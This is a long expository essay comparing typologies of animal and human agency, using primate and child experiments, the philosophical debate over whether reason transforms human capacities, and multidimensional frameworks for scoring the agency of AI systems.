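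A new architecture may not give an animal any new ability at first. For example, a recurrent network can do a job with fewer cells by passing a signal round the same ones several times. Barron and colleagues suggest that such networks spread because they saved energy, and that they made new kinds of memory and learning possible only later.

The three lists sort a few familiar animals as follows. The entries under Dennett apply his definitions to what is known about each animal.

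| | Tomasello | Dennett | Barron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | No agency | Skinnerian | Centralised |
| Honeybee | Not among his examples | Skinnerian, perhaps Popperian | Recurrent |
| Lizard | Goal-directed | At least Skinnerian | Laminated |
| Squirrel | Intentional | Probably Popperian | Laminated |
| Chimpanzee | Rational | Popperian | Laminated |
| Adult human | Socially normative | Gregorian | Reflective |

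Tomasello places lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees in three different types, while Barron and colleagues assign them all the same architecture. Among invertebrates, Barron and colleagues make the finer distinctions. They find two major transitions between a jellyfish and a bee, while Tomasello treats worms as having no agency. Yet worms can do more than react. They learn which signals matter in which context, and they learn more slowly about a signal that has meant nothing in the past.

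The lists also differ on self-monitoring. Tomasello credits great apes with control over their own decision-making, whereas reflection in Barron and colleagues' sense is found only in humans. An ape that goes back to check its first choice seems to have some influence over how it decides, though much less than a person who works out a new method for solving a problem. Dennett's list has no separate category for self-monitoring, so squirrels and chimpanzees fall into the same category. Dennett distinguishes humans by language and culture, and Tomasello by joint goals. Barron and colleagues don't say whether reflection or language came first.

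They say that their list doesn't map easily onto the others, because their transitions are of a different sort. All three lists could therefore be accurate, just as we can sort vehicles by engine, number of wheels or use, but then none would be the definitive list of kinds of agent.

Barron and colleagues also raise a dilemma for anyone who treats a new ability as a major transition. If the ability was useful straight away, ordinary natural selection explains it without any need to call it a transition. If it only became useful later, nothing explains why it evolved. I think Tomasello can accept the first option. He suggests apes came to monitor their own and others' minds because they competed for fruit, which grows in patches that a dominant animal can monopolise. The new tier would have been useful at once, but it could still be a new type of control.

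### One test battery for three species

If humans simply had more of some general ability than apes, children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten were about the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and six were about the social world (learning from others, communicating, and understanding what others see or intend).

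The percentages of correct responses included these:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to fetch a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Locating a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Tracking rewards that change places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
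| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Seeing what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The prediction failed, because children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, while children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so how species rank depends on the kind of task. This is strong evidence against a single scale but weaker evidence for distinct types, because species could just as well differ by degree on several scales. Chimpanzees also outscored orangutans on the physical tasks, and Tomasello classifies both as rational agents, so there are differences of degree within a type.

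Nearly half of the social gap between the children and the chimpanzees comes from one task. The overall social score is the average of three scales, and the social learning scale consists of a single task with three trials. Without that scale, the children's average falls to about 69% and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49%.

Copying is also the part of the battery that critics found least convincing. In their letter *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, De Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008) object that a human experimenter gave the social cues, so the children were watching their own species and the apes were not. The children also had a parent beside them and received spoken instructions, while the apes were alone behind a barrier. Apes learn well from other apes, and wild chimpanzee groups have traditions that they seem to pass on by social learning.

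Herrmann and colleagues reply that most of these differences affected the physical tasks just as much, so the differences can't explain why only the social scores diverged. The children were shyer with the experimenters than the apes were, and the only study that had directly compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. In a similar exchange with Boesch, Tomasello and Call (2008) argue that experiments can control for the species of the tester. These are good replies, although a single comparison of demonstrators is weak evidence. But Herrmann and colleagues also explain that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. If so, a score of 10% partly reflects what apes prefer to do rather than what they can do. Tomasello (2018) has since said that the old contrast, in which children imitate and chimpanzees only reproduce results, needed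 softening.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. If a second executive tier separates apes from other mammals, the battery doesn't detect it, possibly because few of the tasks require an animal to monitor its own decisions. If so, the battery provides much evidence about how skills differ between species but little about layers of control.

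### Sharing after joint work

A second experiment comes closer to the boundary between rational and socially normative agents. In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) studied 240 children aged two or three, in pairs. In the basic set-up, two children pulled on the ends of a rope to bring four marbles within reach. Three marbles rolled to one child and one to the other. The child with three could then hand one over so that each had two.

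In the first of three studies, children of both ages shared more often after pulling together than when they simply found the marbles already divided. But the children might have felt that a marble belonged to the child whose end it started at, so in the second study the marbles started in a single group. Some pairs also worked side by side, each child with a separate rope, to check whether any kind of work was enough. Three-year-olds again shared most after working together, but two-year-olds shared about the same amount in every condition. In the third study, the experimenters made it clear that there would be only one round, so nobody had to keep a partner happy for the next. Nine of twelve pairs of three-year-olds ended up with equal shares after working together, compared with three of twelve after working side by side.

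The chimpanzee studies used twelve animals in twelve pairs. Two chimpanzees in adjacent rooms pulled a board together, and a grape fell from one animal's side onto a see-saw that could deliver it to either of them. In the first version, the unlucky chimpanzee, which had lost the grape, tipped it back and took it in 63% of trials, and its lucky partner never passed it over. When the unlucky chimpanzee could no longer reach the see-saw, the lucky one took the grape in 98% of trials. When the lucky one could not get the grape either way, it gave the grape to its partner in 17% of trials. Whether the two had worked together made no reliable difference in any version.

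Joint work changed how the children shared but had no clear effect on the chimpanzees. This is more telling than the children's greater generosity, which could be a difference of degree and would not by itself make sharing depend on joint work. Hamann and colleagues suggest that humans evolved this response to joint work because they depended on it for food, and anyone who took too much would have struggled to find partners.

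However, the chimpanzees shared so rarely that a small effect would have been hard to detect. When an animal keeps the grape 98% of the time, there is almost no room for collaboration to produce a difference between conditions. Only the last version left much room for a difference, and it had just twelve pairs.

Another objection is that the children received marbles while the apes received food, which might be harder to give up. Discover's *Children share when they work together chimps do not* reports the researchers' reply that children in earlier experiments had shared sweets and toys alike, and that these children were eager to keep their marbles when they had not worked together. The experimenters' choice of pairs may also have reduced sharing among the apes, since *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* notes that chimpanzees mostly beg from, and share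 with, animals they already get on with. It also describes another study in which chimpanzees begged more after cooperating, which led to more sharing, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Later work mostly supports the contrast. In *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, semi-captive chimpanzees did not favour a chimpanzee that had helped them get food over one that had only watched, and whoever stood closest when the food arrived tended to get more. In *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem*, pairs of children who needed the same tool took turns with it, while in pairs of chimpanzees one usually kept it. Bonobos may be more generous, but perhaps only when they give up little by sharing.

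But children become fair gradually. *I Should but I Won't* (Smith, Blake and Harris, 2013) found that children from the age of three said they ought to share equally but did not do so until seven or eight. The younger children correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. *Non-Egalitarian Allocations among Preschool Peers in a Face-to-Face Bargaining Task* (Melis, Floedl and Tomasello, 2015) found five-year-olds more egalitarian than children of three and a half. Three-year-olds recognise the norm of equal sharing, but it starts to guide children's behaviour years earlier in some situations than in others.

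Hamann and colleagues also measured how children divide rewards after joint work, but Tomasello defines socially normative agency by how partners control each other during the work. Although the two probably go together, children's protests and apologies during the work are more direct evidence of this kind of agency.

### Bees, octopuses and ravens

Animals outside the human lineage are a test of whether Tomasello's types describe agency in general or only that lineage. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* argues that there is no reason to begin with reptiles, since many fish and invertebrates show sophisticated behaviour. A honeybee, for example, can find its way around after a few short learning flights, and Barron and colleagues credit insects with working memory, selective attention and a simple ability to model the results of their actions. These abilities would make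 a bee at least a goal-directed agent, with a trace of the imagination that Tomasello associates with intentional agents.

Tomasello can accept this, because he set out to trace the ancestry of humans and his definitions don't mention ancestry. Under those definitions, a bee either has the control system that defines a type or doesn't. But a bee that can model a few consequences falls between two of his types, and if many animals fall between types, the types look more like regions of a continuum.

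Octopuses are hard to classify for another reason. Barron and colleagues place them with the vertebrates, but most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can explore and grasp with little direction from the brain. Each of Tomasello's layers supervises the one below. An octopus might be an intentional agent with unusually independent limbs, or a loose group of goal-directed systems that share a body. Knowing how well its brain can stop an arm that has already found food would help decide between these descriptions.

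Ravens could turn out to be the best evidence for these types of agent. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens perform similarly to great apes on tests of those skills. The last common ancestor of ravens and apes lived more than 300 million years ago and was very different from both. If ravens also monitor their own decisions, the second tier evolved at least twice, in brains with different anatomy, and would be hard to dismiss as just a description of apes. But monkeys also match apes on a similar range of tasks, so ravens' scores don't show that they monitor their decisions. A more direct test would be to hide food in one of two tubes and see whether a raven looks inside only when it doesn't already know where the food is.

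### Real divisions or names for regions

The best argument for real divisions between kinds of agent is that a new layer of control can produce behaviour that improving an existing layer can't. For example, a second device added to a thermostat could detect that the room takes an hour to warm up and switch the heating on earlier. Making the original thermostat more accurate would never achieve this, because it has no information about its own performance. Levin's point that evolution proceeds by small steps doesn't rule out such divisions, since the number of control loops is always a whole number.

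Brains rarely have fully separate control loops. A nematode's brain contains some feedback connections, but Barron and colleagues classify it as centralised because the one-way flow dominates. An insect's brain has about as much feedback as one-way flow. Somewhere between the two, the proportion of feedback must become high enough to count as a new architecture. Self-monitoring also seems to come in degrees, since some mammals only register uncertainty, while apes can find the missing information and reconsider a choice. Tomasello writes only that great apes "may have" special skills of this sort. His publisher, Penguin Random House, describes each type as an increase in the complexity of planning, decision-making and executive control, which sounds more like a scale than a set of distinct kinds.

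One way to decide whether the types are distinct is to see whether the abilities come in clusters. Tomasello predicts that species which are good at controlling themselves will also be good at predicting what others do. But when Herrmann and colleagues compared individuals within each of three species, those with better self-control did better on the physical tasks but not on the social ones. The prediction could still hold between species. Even then, a correlation would also fit a continuum, just as taller people tend to weigh more without falling into distinct types by size. Distinct types would require a gap, with many species that have most of the abilities, many that have few, and hardly any in between. Researchers have tested too few species to say whether there is one.

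The lines between goal-directed, intentional and rational agents therefore seem partly conventional. They follow real differences in control, but researchers who look at other features draw them elsewhere. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* uses its own levels, the fourth of which overlaps with all of Tomasello's types.

Socially normative agency is a stronger candidate for a distinct kind, because another individual partly controls the behaviour. A chimpanzee could become far better at monitoring itself without ever treating a partner's complaint as a reason to change its behaviour. Children take years to become fully fair, but this doesn't count against the distinction, because a distinct kind of agency can develop gradually. Chimpanzees sometimes refuse to continue with a task when a partner gets a better reward, which is a kind of protest. Evidence that the partner accepts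 the protest and shares would most weaken the case for a distinct kind.

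## The argument that reason makes a different kind of agent

Tomasello builds his types of agent by adding layers of control, so his rational agents do what simpler agents do and also monitor themselves. Some philosophers who draw on Aristotle and Kant reject this account of human reason. They hold that reason changes the abilities people seem to share with other animals, so that a person's desire for food differs in kind from a dog's.

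Suppose a hungry dog and a hungry woman both see a sausage on a kitchen plate and reach for it. If a friend asks the woman why she is taking it, she can say that she missed lunch. If the friend then tells her it is her son's dinner, she can accept that missing lunch wasn't a good enough reason and put it back. The dog may also leave the sausage if someone shouts, but nobody expects it to give a reason or withdraw one.

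Boyle (2016), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, criticises a common way of explaining this difference. An *additive* theory first explains perception and desire without mentioning reasons, then adds a separate power of reflection that monitors and regulates what the person believes and does. On this view, the woman has the same sort of desire as the dog, plus the power to approve it or stop it. On the *transformative* view, which Boyle prefers, reason changes what desire is, so she does not have the dog's sort of desire at all. McLear (2022), in *Rationality*, quotes Boyle's description of reason as a rational animal's "distinctive manner of having powers", rather than one more power.

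Colour illustrates the idea. Stripping the paint off a red car leaves the car, but taking the redness away from red would not leave plain colour. Boyle finds in Aristotle the similar idea that humans and dogs are both animals, but being an animal is something different in each. Johann Gottfried von Herder made much the same claim about people in 1772, arguing that reason gives all of a human being's powers a new orientation. *Human Rationality* (2021) questions whether Aristotle and Descartes belong on the sides of the dispute where Boyle places them, but Boyle's main objections to additive theories don't depend on the history.

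### The problems of interaction and unity

Boyle raises two problems for additive theories, both modelled on old objections to Descartes's view that mind and body are separate things. The *interaction problem* is how abilities that are independent of reason could affect it in the right way. Suppose the woman's desire is just a push towards the sausage. If the push moves her hand by itself, then she doesn't take the sausage for a reason, just as she doesn't sneeze for a reason. If she notices the push and decides what to do about it, she still has very little basis for deciding, because she can't tell from the strength of a push whether the sausage is worth eating. It seems that her hunger makes the sausage look worth eating, and that she can agree or disagree. An additive theorist has to explain how a desire with no connection to reasons could do this.

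The same problem arises for perception. People who see a sausage on a plate already have a reason to believe it is there. If seeing it were only an inner event that tends to produce a belief, they would have to treat that event like the reading on a gauge and work out what it indicated.

The *unity problem* is to explain why the woman is entitled to call the hungry animal "I" rather than "it". A rider can notice that her horse is hungry and decide whether to let it graze, but her control over the horse doesn't make its hunger hers. If reflection were a separate power overseeing an animal's desires, the woman could say that the animal in her charge was hungry, but Boyle asks what would entitle her to say "I'm hungry".

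These problems are serious for anyone who thinks of animal desires as blind pushes, but that is a poor description even of the dog's desire. The dog sees the sausage as something to eat, goes round a chair to reach it, and loses interest if it turns out to be rubber. Its desire already has content that a reasoner could assess. An additive theorist can also deny that there is a separate rider. If the dog acquired the power to reflect, it would be reflecting on its own hunger, because the same animal would have both the hunger and the power to reflect.

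Boyle could reply that having two powers isn't the same as being aware of both as one's own. The woman also digests her food, but she has no special awareness of doing it. This reply is fair, so additive theorists still have to explain self-awareness. But transformative theorists do too, since saying that self-awareness belongs to the nature of human desire doesn't explain how it works.

### Korsgaard on reflective endorsement

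The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that the difference lies in how agents relate to the grounds of their actions. On her account, the dog has a ground for what it does, because it is hungry and perceives the sausage as food. But it attends to the sausage, not to the fact that this ground is moving it. The woman is aware that hunger inclines her to take the sausage, so she can ask whether her hunger is a good reason to take it. Once she can ask, the inclination no longer settles what she does. If she takes the sausage, she treats her hunger as a sufficient reason. Korsgaard concludes that self-conscious agents, and only they, must endorse the grounds on which they act.

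People do seem to act on grounds they reject. Someone on a diet may eat the sausage while thinking that she shouldn't, and it would be odd to say that she endorses her reason. Korsgaard can reply that the dieter treats her hunger as sufficient for the moment and so acts against her better judgment. This reply weakens endorsement to something like knowingly acting on a ground. The dieter still differs from the dog, which can be torn between the sausage and the fear of a scolding but can't break a resolution.

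Korsgaard's claim doesn't require the whole transformative view. McLear notes that she reads Kant as saying that rational and non-rational minds differ in kind, but doubts that she means this in Boyle's sense. Korsgaard's picture of a person who steps back from an impulse sounds rather additive, because the impulse is there first. If so, awareness of one's own grounds could be a single new ability that makes a new type of agent, while seeing and wanting stay much as they are in a dog.

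### Apes that reconsider their evidence

Great apes seek missing information and sometimes go back to check a choice, which suggests that they monitor their reasons to some extent. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are humans the only rational animals?*, propose a stricter test, which they apply to beliefs. They first distinguish unreflective from reflective responses to evidence. A dog that smells sausage may expect to find one in the kitchen and stop expecting it when it sees an empty plate. This response is unreflective, and they think many animals are clearly capable of this kind. A reflective response would involve some grasp of the evidence as evidence.

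Melis and Monsó's test for reflection is whether an animal can respond to an *undermining defeater*, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, the woman may learn that the smell is coming from a neighbour's barbecue. There could still be a sausage in her kitchen, but the smell is no longer a reason to think so. What she learns about the barbecue is a higher-order reason, meaning a reason about a reason. Niederl and Virányi (2026) use this term in the title of their response to the argument, *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*. Melis and Monsó conclude that some species can process undermining defeaters, so humans are not the only rational animals even by the strictest standards.

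More recent experiments add to their case. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between containers after giving them evidence about where food was. The chimpanzees tended to change their choice when the new evidence was stronger than the old and to keep it when the new evidence was weaker. They also took account of signs that earlier evidence had been misleading, such as finding that a stone, not food, had made a container rattle. This is hard to explain if they only follow the latest cue. But a chimpanzee might learn that the container holds a stone without thinking about how good its evidence was.

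Korsgaard could also point out that these experiments test beliefs about where food is. A chimpanzee that gives up a belief about a container hasn't asked whether its hunger is a good reason to take another animal's food. The woman faces that kind of question about her son's dinner.

Defenders of the transformative view could instead accept that apes are rational. Boyle's argument concerns what reason does to an animal that has it, so it would be unaffected if other species had reason too, though the boundary would no longer separate humans from all other animals. Defenders would also need to say in advance what behaviour would count as evidence of reason. Looking at the brain won't help much if James Conant, who also defends the view, is right. According to McLear, Conant thinks an animal's sensory equipment could be physiologically indistinguishable from ours in countless respects while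 its capacity to perceive was radically different.

### Habit, skill and MacIntyre's dolphins

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre resists a sharp division between humans and other animals. He argues that dolphins, which hunt together and adjust their actions to one another's, have reasons for acting even though they can't state them. Human beings start with reasons of the same sort. Language later lets them evaluate those reasons, but MacIntyre thinks it only partly transforms their animal nature and they never become independent of it.

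Habit and skill in adults seem to support him. The woman chews her food without thinking about it, and an experienced cook shakes a pan without deciding on each movement.

A transformative theorist can reply that acting for a reason doesn't require thinking about it beforehand. If someone asks the cook why she is shaking the pan, she can say at once, without having to watch her hands to find out, that she is keeping the onions from sticking. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward makes a related criticism of research that explains the mind through the body's skilled dealings with its surroundings. He thinks this research tends to treat reason as a separate layer on top of skill, and he uses Boyle's contrast to argue against that view.

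The cook's skill illustrates Ward's point. She learned it partly from instructions, and she will change how she cooks if someone points out that she is spilling oil. A dog can get better at catching a ball, but nobody can improve its technique by explaining what it is doing wrong.

Hunger is a worse example for Boyle's idea of a complete transformation, and fits MacIntyre's idea of a partial one better. If the woman has to fast before an operation, she can understand why and decide not to eat, but she stays hungry. Nobody would say that her hunger was mistaken or that she should have reasoned herself out of it. Reason has changed what she does about her hunger much more than it has changed the hunger.

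### A moderate transformative view

McLear argues that there is a position between the two Boyle contrasts. On the *essentialist* version of the transformative view, which McLear finds in Boyle, Herder and Hegel, nobody can say what human perception or desire is without referring to reason, so a woman and a dog don't see or want a sausage in the same sense. On the moderate version, which McLear calls *actualist*, reason affects when these capacities operate and what they are about, but they remain the same capacities other animals have.

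McLear argues that a capacity can produce different results and still be the same capacity, against the possible objection that a capacity is defined by what it does. Wrapping a crystal glass in bubble wrap changes what will happen when it is knocked, but the glass is as fragile as before. In the same way, the woman may want to save the sausage for her son, which no dog could want, and still have the same basic capacity for desire as a dog.

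McLear mainly aims to interpret Kant, who often describes a person's animal side as in conflict with reason. That conflict would be strange to stress if reason had already transformed the animal side. The point isn't decisive, because someone's considered beliefs can also conflict, and McLear grants that reason can conflict with itself. But the conflict between hunger and a decision to fast is easier to understand if hunger doesn't depend on reason.

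*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, the abstract of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, attacks essentialism more directly. The speaker argues that if other animals don't perceive in precisely our sense, they don't perceive at all. An essentialist can reply that humans and dogs perceive in different specific ways, just as red and blue are different colours. But then humans and dogs must have something in common that makes them both perceivers. For example, both find out where a sausage is and use this to guide their movements. If essentialists accept this, it is less clear what they deny that McLear accepts.

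### How a child becomes a reasoner

A baby grabs at food much as a puppy does, and a few years later she can explain why her brother should have the last sausage. Nobody sees a break between the two stages. The transformative view allows for gradual change, but its defenders need to explain what changes.

Boyle answers in *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012) that "rational" describes the kind of animal a human being is. A baby belongs to that kind before she can reason, so she never changes from one kind to another. This doesn't remove the difficulty. If the baby's hunger already differs from a puppy's, nothing she does shows the difference. If it doesn't differ yet, the transformation happens later and still needs an explanation.

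John McDowell, whose *Mind and World* (1994) inspired much of this debate, accepts that human beings are "born mere animals" and become thinkers later, through upbringing and above all by learning a language. The change could be gradual, just as mammals arose without a first mammal, but this does little to explain how upbringing produces it.

Boyle's later book *Transparency and Reflection* makes the change easier to describe. As Roessler explains in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle now treats one basic form of self-awareness as essential to the human mind and reflection as a further accomplishment. A small child could then be aware of wanting the sausage before she could consider whether she had a good reason to take it. Roessler calls this a strikingly additive element in a transformative theory and questions how it fits with the rest.

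MacIntyre gives the most concrete account. Children learn to stand back from their desires because adults and other children make them do it. When a girl grabs her brother's sausage, her father tells her that it isn't hers and asks what she would say if her brother took her food. After many such exchanges she begins to ask herself similar questions. But her father can only teach her to judge her desire for the sausage if she already has that desire, and the desire she learns to judge must be the same one. McLear's moderate version explains this more easily than the essentialist one, because in the moderate version the desire survives the change and the child gains a new way of deciding whether to act on it.

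## Measuring agency on several dimensions

Agents might also differ by degree in several respects at once. A two-year-old, for example, is better than an adult chimpanzee at sharing goals but worse at monitoring its own decisions. On this view, we don't have to decide which is more of an agent, because there may be no fact about that beyond how much of each ability they have.

Most of the detailed proposals come from people who study AI, because AI systems combine abilities in ways that animals don't. For example, a program can play the board game Go better than any human but be unable to do anything else.

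### Seven capacities

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe agency through seven capacities. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, list them as follows:

1. *Representation*: detecting features of the surroundings, of the system's own state and of the actions open to it.
2. *Goal-directedness*: having goals or values and spending energy or thought on them.
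3. *Expectation*: using the first two capacities to work out how good each available action is likely to be.
4. *Decision-making*: selecting an action and starting it.
5. *Planning and self-monitoring*: forming sequences of actions and carrying them out over time.
6. *Learning*: noticing when a result differs from what the system expected, and adjusting.
7. *Autonomy*: exercising the other six without outside control.

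Each capacity comes in degrees, and a system's position on all seven makes up its agency profile. A sponge larva's profile is low. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. The agency profile of a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty is also low. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents, as long as we remember how limited they are. A grain of sand might drift along the same path as the larva, but it doesn't guide its movement by sensing its surroundings.

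Low levels of agency are easy to rank. A motion-sensitive light switch only produces a fixed response to a stimulus, so the vacuum cleaner clearly has more agency. Chai and Railton think that higher levels are hard to place on a single scale. They suggest treating each agent as a point in a space with one axis for each capacity, where clusters of points might correspond to different types of agent.

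If agents form clusters along these dimensions, someone could believe that agency has both degrees and types. Tomasello's intentional and rational agents might be two clusters, though nobody has measured enough animals on all seven dimensions to find out. Clusters among AI systems would be harder to interpret, because they might only reflect which combinations of abilities companies find profitable. Clusters could also miss differences in how agents control their behaviour. Two birds could get the same score for planning even if one finds its food store by following a remembered route and the other by consulting a mental map.

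The seven axes aren't independent. Chai and Railton define expectation as a combination of representation and goals, so a system can't have much expectation without some of both.

### The same system with different scores

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung 2025) measures agency on five dimensions. The most basic is *goal-directedness*. A system has at least a little of it if it seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. Like Dennett, Dung attributes goals wherever this helps to predict or explain behaviour. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it doesn't keep seeking any state.

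To be more goal-directed, an agent must choose actions by the value of their likely results rather than from habit. Psychologists can test for this in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. A rat that acts on the value of the result presses less the next time it can, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing.

Dung's other dimensions are:

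- *Autonomy*: starting to act without a prompt, and relying on what the system has learned more than on what its designer put in.
- *Efficacy*: changing the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning*: pursuing a goal through several steps over time.
- *Intentionality*: acting for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

Reflection on reasons, which Korsgaard thinks sets human agents apart, is therefore only the upper part of one dimension. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on the other four dimensions. Dung accepts that this diminishes their agency. That would be a harsh judgment if agency were measured by a single score, but the profile shows that they can still think and decide even though they can no longer move things.

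Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction, *efficacy* is the power to affect an environment, *goal complexity* depends on how many subgoals the agent has to balance and put in order, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can do. They scored four systems, of which the two language models are no longer current:

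| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung says that language models without added tools lack even minimal autonomy and efficacy, because they wait for a prompt and produce only text. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for both, because it composes its answers by itself and those answers can influence what people think and do. They agree with Dung about what the program does but count different things as efficacy.

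Researchers also disagree about which dimensions to include. Dung's list omits generality, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's omits intentionality. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) proposes four, including the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how.

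A single dimension may also combine several things, which is why *Active Inference* (2026) objects to levels of autonomy. In Dung's account, for example, autonomy covers both starting to act and learning from experience, but an alarm clock starts to act without learning from experience.

### Comparing three agents

Suppose three invented agents have these scores:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
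|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under Dung's rule, one agent has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A has more agency than C because it scores higher on autonomy and generality and the same on the other two dimensions. B also has more agency than C. But neither A nor B has more agency than the other, because A scores higher on autonomy and generality and B scores higher on efficacy and goal complexity.

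Mathematicians call this a *partial ordering*, because the rule ranks some pairs but not others. An unranked pair is not a tie. If A and B had equal agency, a small improvement to A would put it ahead. But if A's autonomy rises from 3 to 4, B still has more efficacy, so the rule still doesn't rank them.

Adding up the scores would rank every pair or declare it equal. A and B both total 10, and C totals 5. However, a total depends on how much weight each dimension gets. If efficacy counts double, B beats A by 14 to 11. If generality counts double instead, A beats B by 14 to 11. With weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ for the four dimensions in the order of the table, the differences between the totals are:

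$$
\begin{aligned}
S_A-S_C&=2w_1+3w_4\\
S_B-S_C&=w_1+3w_2+w_3\\
S_A-S_B&=(w_1+3w_4)-(3w_2+w_3)
\end{aligned}
$$

If all the weights are positive, the first two differences are also positive, so C always comes last. The third difference can be positive, negative or zero.

People can weight the dimensions of agency to suit a purpose. An insurer who wants to know how much damage a system could do might give most weight to efficacy, while an employer who wants one system to do many jobs might care more about generality. The resulting scores don't measure how much agency the systems have apart from those purposes.

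Adding up levels also assumes that all the steps are the same size, but nobody has shown that moving from level 1 to level 2 of autonomy is as big a change as moving from level 3 to level 4 of generality. Dung's rule doesn't need this assumption, because it only uses the order of the levels within each dimension.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score already contains a choice of weights, because it combines how much impact a system has with where it acts. A minor impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if the system works through people and 3 in the physical world, and each step up in impact adds a point. A system with complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same score as a robot with a minor impact on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weights may need to change for different uses.

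"More of an agent" still has a clear meaning when one agent is at least equal to another on every dimension and ahead on some. This is often true of an agent compared with its own past. A child who learns to plan further ahead and loses no other ability has become more of an agent, however the dimensions are weighted. The phrase is also clear if the speaker means one particular dimension, or if the context settles the weights.

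Dung's rule ranks three of the six pairs of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's systems. Claude ranks above ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The rule can't rank Waymo against Claude, because Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. These results don't depend much on the exact scores. For example, raising AlphaGo's efficacy score to 3, on the grounds that it controls its simulated board completely, would leave all six results unchanged.

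Adding a dimension can't reverse a ranking, but it can remove one. If scores on different dimensions were unrelated and no two agents ever tied, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents would beat the other on all $n$ dimensions would be

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

That is one in eight for four dimensions and one in 64 for seven.

A short list of dimensions can therefore make agents look easier to rank than they are. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) grade systems on how they generate actions, how well they model the results and how they adapt. Dung's rule, applied to these grades, ranks all five of their examples, from lowest to highest: a thermostat, a language model, a self-driving car, a robotic gripper and a human being. The gripper ranks above the car because it changes its own settings after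 a success or failure, while the car only adjusts to road conditions. The gripper ranks above the language model partly because none of the three dimensions measures how many different things a system can do.

### A minimum with degrees above it

Comparing agents by their profiles doesn't by itself settle what counts as an agent. Dung requires a minimum of goal-directedness before the other dimensions count. A robot that chose its movements at random could act without help and affect the world, so it would seem to have some autonomy and efficacy. Dung says it is not an agent, because without a goal its independence serves no purpose.

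*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a September preprint from the company Wyrde AI, sets a more demanding minimum with five parts. The system needs goals that it keeps over time, perception of its situation, a way to weigh how much the situation matters, a choice of behaviour within limits, and feedback that can change what it does later. Each part must be at least partly present. Ferreira calls this minimum "a floor, not a score" and argues that agency above it comes in degrees, though not along a single scale. The proposal is theoretical, and he reports no experiments.

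Ferreira describes degrees of agency by scoring nine elements as absent (0), partial (½) or full (1) and averaging the scores. Five of the elements make up the minimum for agency, three concern whether, when and how to act, and the last is a record of behaviour that others can inspect.

A system can have a higher average score than another and still fail Ferreira's minimum for agency, which requires five parts. Ferreira scores several traditions in AI research. Programs that plan from beliefs, desires and intentions get only 44%, but a system built this way would be an agent because it has all five parts. Software that decides when to interrupt its user gets 61%, but a system built only on that model would not be an agent because it has no fixed limits on what it may choose. In a weighted total, a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another, but it can't make up for a missing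 part under Ferreira's minimum.

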